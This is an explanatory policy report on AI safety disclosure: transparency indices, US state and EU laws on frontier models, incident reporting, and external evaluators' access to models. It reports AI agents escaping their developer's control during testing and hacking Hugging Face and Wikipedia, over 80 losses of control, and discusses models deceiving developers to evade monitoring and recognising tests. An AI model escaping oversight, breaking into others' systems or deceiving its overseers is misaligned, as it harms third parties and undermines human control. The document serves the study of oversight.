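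Some indicators reward a company for being open, whatever it reveals. The safe harbour indicator gives a point for disclosing the company's policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Read literally, this means a company could earn the point by announcing that it would sue them. In other cases, the researchers award a point to a company that lacks a piece of information if it says so and names the firm that has it. This scoring is fair for measuring openness but would make no sense for measuring safety.

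A more serious limit of the Safety Index is that its panel can miss problems a company has not disclosed. In July 2026, the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning signs in late May, several days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the company did not disclose them until 26 August, so the panel could not take them into account.

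Despite these limits, the indices show readers which questions a company has left unanswered, and may prompt companies to answer some of them. Several US companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models against theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so, according to an earlier study. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had described their measures. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the change to the index, because some companies disclosed this information for the first time in response to it.

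### Voluntary disclosure of incidents

A system card describes the results of planned tests. The public also needs to learn about unplanned failures, and companies have had even more freedom to decide what to reveal about these. In early September 2026, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting cyberattacks by "escaped AI agents". According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI was responding to a breakout that spring that had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany and that it had not reported. The company said it was reviewing how it reports such cases and working with dozens of regulators around the world.

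How much such a framework achieves depends largely on what counts as an incident. A rule that covered only attacks on outsiders would not have applied to what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Other developers would have wanted to know about these early signs, because their own agents might behave the same way. But under a much broader rule, regulators could miss the important reports among hundreds of trivial ones, because companies that test thousands of agents see a lot of odd behaviour.

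The starting point for any deadline matters almost as much. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after it found the connection. But that was more than three weeks after the June alert, when staff had advised that the evaluation could continue. A company that judges the seriousness of its own incidents can make this kind of mistake in good faith. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did, but a victim can report only the attacks it notices.

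The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds. Unlike a report of an attack, this would warn governments before any damage occurs.

### Why companies withhold information

The most common explanation for not publishing information is competition. Anthropic told the Transparency Index researchers that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that keeping it private protected the company's competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators. Some companies declined to take part. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

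Google withheld information on 30 indicators and gave specific reasons for some of them. It said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting material that corrupts the model. It also argued that competitors or attackers could combine figures on computing power with other facts to work out how it builds its models, even if the figures might seem harmless individually. For environmental effects, it pointed out that the industry has no standard reporting method.

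These arguments have some force for the subjects they address, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold safety test results. A competitor learns little about how to build a model from the number of times testers attacked it or the share of harmless requests it refused. Security is a better reason for withholding some details, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, but companies can often give a useful general description. Google and Anthropic both cited security or secrecy elsewhere, yet disclosed enough about their protections against theft to earn the point for that indicator.

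Wan and colleagues suggest a reason that did not come from the companies themselves. Good results on ability tests help sell a model, while a published risk could strengthen a lawsuit by someone the model has harmed. This would explain why twelve companies published results on ability but only four published results on risk. It would also fit the high scores of IBM and Writer, whose customers are businesses that build products on the models. These businesses take on some of the risk, so they have reason to demand evidence about safety before they buy.

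IBM's openness shows that a commercial company can disclose this much. It is less certain that a frontier developer could do so without harming its business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that has invested far more in a model has more to lose if a rival copies its methods. It may also have more alarming results to report. A developer that publishes such results while its competitors stay silent can look like the most dangerous company in the industry, even if it is only the most honest. This disadvantage would shrink if its competitors had to publish their results too.

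## What does the law require companies to disclose, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union requires more disclosure and can impose much larger fines. The United States has no equivalent federal law, although Congress is debating a bill on audits. In the three states and the EU, the public gets plans and summaries, while incident reports and assessments of internal use go confidentially to a government office.

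The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU column in the table combines the binding AI Act with a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it.

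| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
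| What the public gets | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted annual audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Who gets the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
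| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What a company may redact from published documents | Trade secrets and details that affect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
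| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

California's law, which the other two states largely copied, deals only with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover wrong medical advice or a prompt injection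 that empties one person's bank account.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of internal use. The company chooses the thresholds and procedures, but the state can fine it for not following them. The risk of fines gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a specific promise is easier to break.

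The company must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, the report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

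The law does not require companies to disclose the details an outsider would need to judge the results, such as the number of attempts, the scores with and without safeguards, or the margin of error. It encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice. For tests concerning weapons, a company could probably comply with a summary that has as little detail as the one reporting 300 failed attempts on the essay tutoring assistant.

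A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it first appears. Any one of four events counts as a "critical safety incident":

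- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

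An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved stolen credentials but caused no injuries or billion-dollar loss, could qualify only as the last of these. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, not trying to make them deceive the company. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Companies would not have to report a theft of model weights that hurt no one, unless it later led to a catastrophe.

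Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity is likely to worry such a company more. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

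### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the stricter first version would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

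The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law almost word for word, but differs in a few important ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. They must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years, and help pay for the office that oversees them. That office can write new rules on what companies must report or publish, so New York could require better test reports without passing another law.

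New York's deadline for incident reports also starts at a different point. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test alone. Suppose an alert arrives on a Monday and staff wrongly conclude it is harmless. Under California's wording, the company could argue that it discovered nothing until it reopened the case weeks later. In New York and Illinois, a court could ask whether the facts available that Monday would have led a reasonable person to believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI's staff made a judgement of this kind after the alert in June 2026.

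Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their note-taking.

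Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, including the law's requirements for the company's own framework. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework sets poor thresholds, as long as the company followed it.

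California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what happened to their report. New York's law has no such provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The omission is significant because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state about an incident the company has chosen not to report.

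### California's rules for auditors

Unlike Illinois, California is setting standards for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example after cybersecurity lapses or misleading audit reports.

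These organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their own methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 does not require them to publish what they find at any company. A second law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents it as proof that California is taking the lead on assessing AI's risks. That description is generous, because the law lets developers operate without any audit. The strongest incentive to get one is probably the risk of lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.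 A company that expects lawsuits may decide that an audit is worth paying for.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they are based. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must test it, including by red teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

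Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on the model's risks and the measures against them. The AI Office gets these documents unredacted, apart from anything that national security law protects. American state officials, by contrast, generally receive the summaries or redacted documents described above. Companies publish summarised versions of the documents they send the AI Office only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which leaves them considerable discretion.

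The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test each model, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip this if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found no suitable evaluators. The second exception could be important while qualified evaluators are scarce.

European incident rules cover more than the American ones. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. It is less certain whether the European rules apply to a model that a company never intends to sell, because the Act's duties depend on placing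 a model on the market.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or providing false information, which gives it more power than an office that must rely on quarterly summaries.

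### The White House Accord and the federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore adds little to what Illinois will require from 2028, except that it includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, and could take effect sooner.

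According to Reuters, a bill from some members of Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, and legislators were still debating regulation in mid-November. These audits would examine the model itself, whereas the Illinois audit examines whether a company has followed the rules. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

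A federal audit law would not automatically replace the state laws. All three states let companies follow a federal standard instead, but only if a state agency has designated it and its incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. In California and New York, doing so would excuse a company only from reporting incidents, so it would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports. Illinois would excuse it from the whole act, but only if the federal standard also required equivalent audits. Congress could explicitly override the state laws, and the wording of that provision may matter as much to outside researchers as the audits.

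### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, relying mainly on laws much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests, and endangered people by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta wants a court to order safer testing and impose penalties. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

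According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence, with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those communications described only some of the incidents, and in general terms. If this is accurate, the state had a count of the incidents but not the internal records it would need to work out what went wrong in each one.

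OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the suit. Johnson (2026) also asked the company to comment on the allegations, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* includes no reply. OpenAI had previously acknowledged a general need for more transparency about such behaviour. In its 16 September framework for disclosing incidents, it promises to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That promise concerns future disclosures and does not answer the allegation about the subpoenas.

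The complaint gives only one side of the dispute. Companies often argue that a subpoena is too broad, and some of the redactions may protect victims whose systems are still vulnerable. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because it could include anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that broke into another company's servers. Accounts of the order of events in July differ too. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says the company made the connection itself and then informed Hugging Face. Internal records could settle the order of events and show how many incidents OpenAI's own monitoring missed.

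SB 53 would not necessarily have required companies to disclose those records. A company must report a loss of control that injures nobody only if it also involves deception and materially increases catastrophic risk, so a company could have dozens of such incidents and report none. The quarterly summaries on internal use might include them, but a summary of a company's own assessment is a poor substitute for the logs. Reuters also noted that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

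### Trade secrets and free speech

Companies have a reasonable claim to keep some information secret, and the state laws let them do so. They can redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. The incident reports and internal-use summaries they send to the state are exempt from public records requests.

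Nobody routinely checks whether a redaction is justified. A company could redact the number of attempts in a red-teaming exercise as a trade secret, and readers would have no way to challenge it. In California and New York, the company keeps the unredacted original unless an investigator obtains it, and the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas suggests that obtaining it could take a long time. Illinois is better in this respect because the auditor will see the originals every year. SB 315 does not specifically require the auditor to judge the redactions, but a dishonest redaction would be harder to hide.

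The objection that disclosure laws compel speech is distinctly American. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in a business's advertising. Developers could argue that disclosures about "catastrophic risk" are neither factual nor uncontroversial, since experts disagree about how likely such disasters are. They could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

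The comparison with social media is limited because the social media law made companies take public positions on contested political categories, whereas a transparency report mostly covers what a company's own tests found. SB 53 also lets each company set its own thresholds and describe its own approach, so it is harder to argue that the state is dictating an opinion. A confidential incident report to a safety agency resembles what many other industries already file. The published assessments of catastrophic risk are the most likely target for a legal challenge. A duty to publish plain numbers, such as counts of attempts and successes, might be easier to defend than the summaries the laws now require.

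### Do the state laws conflict?

Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three states' laws so similar that their shared template has become, in effect, a national standard. The texts mostly support the second view. They all use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten topics for the framework and the same grounds for redaction. A company can write one framework for all three states if it meets New York's demand for detail, and it can report every incident within 72 hours.

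Some duplication remains. A developer has to deal with a different agency in each state, file ownership statements in New York and Illinois on different schedules, and pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. These costs are modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The better argument for a federal law is that a fourth or fifth state might not follow the template. The White House has already tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order that, according to IAPP, threatens lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

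The industry group TechNet has made a more specific complaint about the Illinois audit. At a committee hearing in May 2026, its representative said the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, Capitol Wolf reported. Amendments that week had already clarified who could act as an auditor and what an audit should include, partly at the request of Anthropic and Senate Republicans. They had also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. California's criteria for auditors could eventually supply a standard, but they are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

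### Should disclosure depend on a release date?

State transparency reports are due when a company releases a model, and the EU's model reports are due at about the same time. This timing is practical because companies already publish system cards at release, and customers want the information when they start using a product. But the weeks before a release are the busiest in a model's development. If a report has to be ready before sales can begin, managers will make sure it is finished on time but may care less about its quality. Safety researchers then spend those weeks finishing documents when they could be investigating odd results. Outside testers can also get very little time, as when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

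Disclosure at release also comes too late for some of the most serious risks. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and an agent can escape while the company is still testing it. If the most capable models stay inside the company for months, a rule based on releases gives the public information only about weaker ones. It may also lead people to believe that a model is harmless until customers can use it. None of the state laws would have required a transparency report for the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack.

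Companies could instead report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, or within a month after each release. They would have time to do the work properly, and a quarterly report could cover unreleased models that are much more capable than anything on sale. Companies could publish that part a few months later to protect their commercial plans. But a new model might be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company read about its risks. That is tolerable only if each model is a modest step beyond the last, so that the old model's results are still a fair guide to the new one, and if the safeguards have some safety margin. The faster models improve, the more often companies would have to report.

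Requiring a report before any internal use would close that gap but make the rush worse. Developers produce new checkpoints quickly, and staff may start using one within days. Companies would also object to describing products their competitors did not yet know about.

Existing laws contain parts of a compromise. The state laws require companies to send quarterly summaries on internal use, but only to officials. The EU's Code lets a company acting in good faith deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one on time. The Illinois audit runs on a calendar schedule, so it can examine how a company decides when to test and what to disclose, whether or not a release is near. A short public version of the quarterly summaries would be a small addition to these rules. It could state how many unreleased models were in internal use, whether any had crossed a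 risk threshold, and how often the company had lost control of an agent, without revealing how the models work.

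## Which institutions need access, and to what?

Suppose a company claims that its model's safeguards block help with a biological weapon. Regulators, university researchers and business customers may all want to check this, but they need different evidence because they have different decisions to make. Giving all of them everything would spread dangerous information widely, and somebody would probably leak it, but few of them could check the claim with only a system card.

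| Institution | What it has to decide | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the company broke a rule, and whether to restrict the model | Unredacted test reports and the power to order a new test | The model's weights |
| Government testing institute | How dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards hold | The model before release, with safeguards on and off, and details of the filters | The company's commercial plans |
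| Auditor | Whether the company's statements match its records | Raw test logs, version history and staff to question | Secrets unrelated to the claim |
| Academic researcher | Why safeguards fail and whether the tests are sound | A stable version of the model, some view of its workings and freedom to publish | Real weapons information, in most cases |
| Vulnerability coordinator | Which companies to warn, and how urgently | A full report of the flaw and a contact at each company | The dangerous answers themselves |
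| Other developer with the same flaw | How to repair its own model | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | The first company's weights or filters |
| Business customer | Whether to build a product on the model | Failure rates for the version and settings it will use, and notice of changes | The prompts that beat the safeguards |
| Insurer | What to charge and how much to cover | Failure rates, past incidents and the number of clients using the same model | The prompts that beat the safeguards |
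| The public | Whether to trust the company and the rules | The main figures, who did the tests and what they could not test | Anything that would help an attacker |

A vulnerability coordinator is an organisation that receives reports of flaws, passes them to the affected companies and follows up on repairs.

### The difficult cases

A regulator needs the power to order new tests, as the European Commission can, because documents can't contain the results of a test nobody ran. If a company tested its safeguards only in English, even its complete files would contain nothing about other languages. The regulator doesn't need to employ the biologists who would carry out a new test, because a government testing institute could do that and report back.

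An auditor can confirm that the company made the number of attempts it reported, on the model it named. Judging the attackers' skill takes different expertise. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that companies in the White House Accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. How useful these audits are will depend on whether the auditors can commission tests or only read files.

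Other developers need the most sensitive information, because they have to reproduce a flaw before they can repair it. But each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. A coordinator with accounts on all the main models could test them for the flaw and send the details only to companies whose models have it. This works less well for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot repair the copies that people already have.

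A customer that trains the model further, such as a drug company using its own documents, may accidentally weaken the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. The developer's published results would then no longer apply. An insurer needs more than a low failure rate to set a price, because a single jailbreak could affect every client that uses the model at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

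Ordinary readers, who cannot check the claim themselves, can judge whether an independent tester had a fair chance to disprove it if the published summary states what kind of access the tester had and for how long.

### Kinds of access

The simplest kind of access lets a tester send the model requests and read the answers, as any customer could. This will reveal safeguards that fail often. But if the safeguards never fail, the tester cannot tell whether they stopped a dangerous answer or the model was unable to produce one.

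Testers can settle that question by querying the model with its safeguards off. The company supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and lets the tester switch off the filters.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces can help a tester tell whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer or is disguising a refusal, and may contain signs that the model recognised the test. They are only a clue, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

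*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes all of this as black-box access, because the tester cannot see inside the model. The paper notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

Grey-box access gives testers a partial view of the inside of a model, such as the probability it calculates for each possible next word or word fragment before it picks one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. A tester who asks 100 times can estimate this only to within about ten percentage points either way, while one who can see the probabilities can read it off at once. This advantage shrinks if the model reasons at length before answering. The drawback for the company is that somebody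 could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses, is also a grey-box method in this scheme. It can show how easily further training removes the model's refusals and what knowledge the model still has without them. This matters most if customers can also fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal it and fine-tune it themselves.

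White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter a model's internal activity as the model runs. Researchers who altered this activity in models with downloadable weights found dangerous abilities that queries had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried such methods on a closed commercial model. The company could provide this access without handing over the weights, through a special interface or a room at its offices.

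Some of the evidence is in company documents or in what staff know. Documents can show which biology topics a company removed from the training data, and how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. That helped, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Staff can explain odd results, and evaluators embedded in a company could ask them as questions arise.

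### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. To make this more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to one of the Code's standards. The lowest standard is, confusingly, "best practice", which refers to what model providers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. "State of the art" refers to the forefront of research, and "more innovative" to anything beyond that.

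| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries with safeguards on and off, checkpoints, reasoning traces | AL1 plus fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | AL2 plus internal activity and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, performance of the filters | AL1 plus the methods of internal tests and detailed settings | AL2 plus full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
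| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

For the biological weapon claim, AL1 would let testers answer the basic question by comparing results with and without safeguards. AL2 would let them study how the filters treat borderline requests and whether a little extra training removes the refusals. AL3 is probably worth the risk only if testers suspect that the model is hiding what it knows. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 with existing legal and technical protections.

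Few evaluators get even the time that AL1 requires. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and Apollo had even less with GPT-6 Astra. Seeing the probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, because testers need fewer samples, but extra documents help little if testers have no time to read them. But over a test of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the results no longer describe the version on sale.

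Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could interpret the match with the Code differently. They also acknowledge that they based the levels on public information, so some companies may already give more access than they disclose.

### How governments get models before release

UK AISI depends on companies' willingness to take part. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta agreed in 2023 to let it test their models before release. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without letting it test them first. Companies wanted to know how the tests worked and how long they would take, and reportedly worried that other countries would demand the same. The British government indicated in 2024 that it might make safety requirements for leading developers compulsory, but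 two years later the tests were still voluntary.

Cooperation improved between the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and two government bodies, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The companies gave both bodies several versions of their filters and told them about known vulnerabilities and how the safeguards worked. Charnock and colleagues use this as an example of AL2.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, Business Standard reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had not given UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which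 it said was available only to certain US organisations. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The Trump administration has since dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can therefore share models with UK AISI again, but the episode showed how quickly the US government could interrupt an arrangement between a British institute and an American company.

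CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also relies on voluntary cooperation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent director, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Critics fear political pressure could change or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

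The centre still contributes to guidance and research tools. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. It also helped Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale found that models answered most of them even when they recognised the possible danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The public can therefore still learn something about how models in general handle risky chemistry, but it has lost the government's own reports on particular models.

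A separate American process is more secretive. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer to give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers check the assessments. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

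This process would do little to check our company's claim, because it covers cyberattacks, not biological weapons. Even for cyberattacks, customers and researchers would learn nothing from a classified result, though it could help officials protect a power grid.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what either institute's agreements with companies allow it to publish. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* noted in 2025 that the exact terms of evaluators' access were not public. Each institute could partly fix this by publishing a standard agreement that states who reviews its findings and what those reviewers can remove.

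### Both sides have secrets

A company wants to protect its weights, its training methods and the weak points of its filters. An evaluator testing for biological risks wants to protect its questions, which may contain dangerous or classified information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes this conflict using sets. *P*<sub>C</sub> is what the company wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs to know, while *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>C</sub> is what the company needs to know. A mutual privacy problem exists if *P*<sub>C</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>C</sub> are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs information the other wants to hide.

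If someone is testing a company's unprotected model with questions about biological weapons, the company will want to know that they are staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to read the requests, even though the company may not otherwise need the test questions.

A company that sees an evaluator's questions could prepare for the test. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and ran weaker emission controls the rest of the time. An AI company would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and owns the computers used for it. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Some companies promise not to store certain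 customers' requests, but an evaluator has no good way to verify this.

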